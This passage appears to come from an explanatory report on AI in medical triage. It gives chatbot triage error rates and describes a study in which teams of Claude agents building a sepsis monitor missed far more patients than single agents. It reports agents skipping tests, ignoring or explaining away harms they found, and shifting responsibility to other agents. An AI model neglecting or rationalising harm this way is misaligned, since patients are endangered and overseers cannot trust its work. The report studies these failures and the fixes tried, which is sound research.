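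Tests on other conditions have mostly found more caution. The 15 chatbots that Weilnhammer and colleagues tested under-triaged 5.5% of psychiatric emergencies, and 97% of all their errors overstated the urgency. The chatbots ranked the cases in a similar order and differed mainly in where they placed the thresholds between urgency levels. Those that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. Weilnhammer and colleagues therefore tried correcting each chatbot's thresholds with a fixed rule that converted its stated urgency level into another. This improved accuracy on reworded versions of the same cases without causing more missed emergencies. Whether it would work on new patients is unknown, but a team that can't adjust a model's threshold could try the same approach with its own labelled cases.

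Models can also differ in skill. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested models on questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of the high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. Over-triage was between 5% and 7% for all three, so GPT-5.5's lower miss rate did not come from raising more false alarms.

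### Teams of agents

A model that detects dangers when it works alone may miss them when it works with others. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to build a small sepsis monitor that would decide which patients to treat. Treatment cost $4,000 a patient and discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The monitor was supposed to catch at least 95% of septic patients and keep the average cost below $1,000. No monitor could meet both goals on the test data, so the agents had to decide how many misses to accept.

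In some runs, one agent built the whole monitor. In others, a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents, all running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the monitors built by teams had a detection rate for septic patients 59 percentage points lower than those built by one agent. They missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 septic patients in the test set. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five points or less for two other Claude models.

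To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' transcripts. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished monitor on real data and so to discover that it was missing patients. When they did, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or treated it as another agent's responsibility. Across all five models, a single agent's monitor caught 24 percentage points more of the septic patients than a team's. Among runs that matched on whether any agent had tested the monitor, found harm and tried to fix it, the gap shrank to four points. This is good evidence that neglected responsibility explains much of the gap, though the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random.

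In one version, the researchers told every programmer to report safety concerns to the manager, who would decide what to do, but this did not close the gap. One likely reason is that an agent that never tests the whole system has nothing to report. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety also failed to close the gap, as did having agents review each other's work, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models but was unreliable.

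Naming one programmer as safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for the safety of the finished monitor and could change any part of it, including other agents' work. The most reliable arrangement was to have both a lead and a written safety specification, which the manager gave to everyone before work began. The specification alone helped a little, apparently by making the agents more cautious in their own parts, since they did not test the whole system more often. A doctor in the Swedish alarm study had suspected a similar problem among hospital staff.

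The same arrangement also helped agents building a news recommender. The gap between teams and single agents was smaller on that task, and neglected responsibility explained it less clearly. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of the five models on the sepsis task and the smallest on the news task, so a team's results on one task are a poor guide to its results on another. All the agents ran on Claude models, and other companies' models may behave differently.
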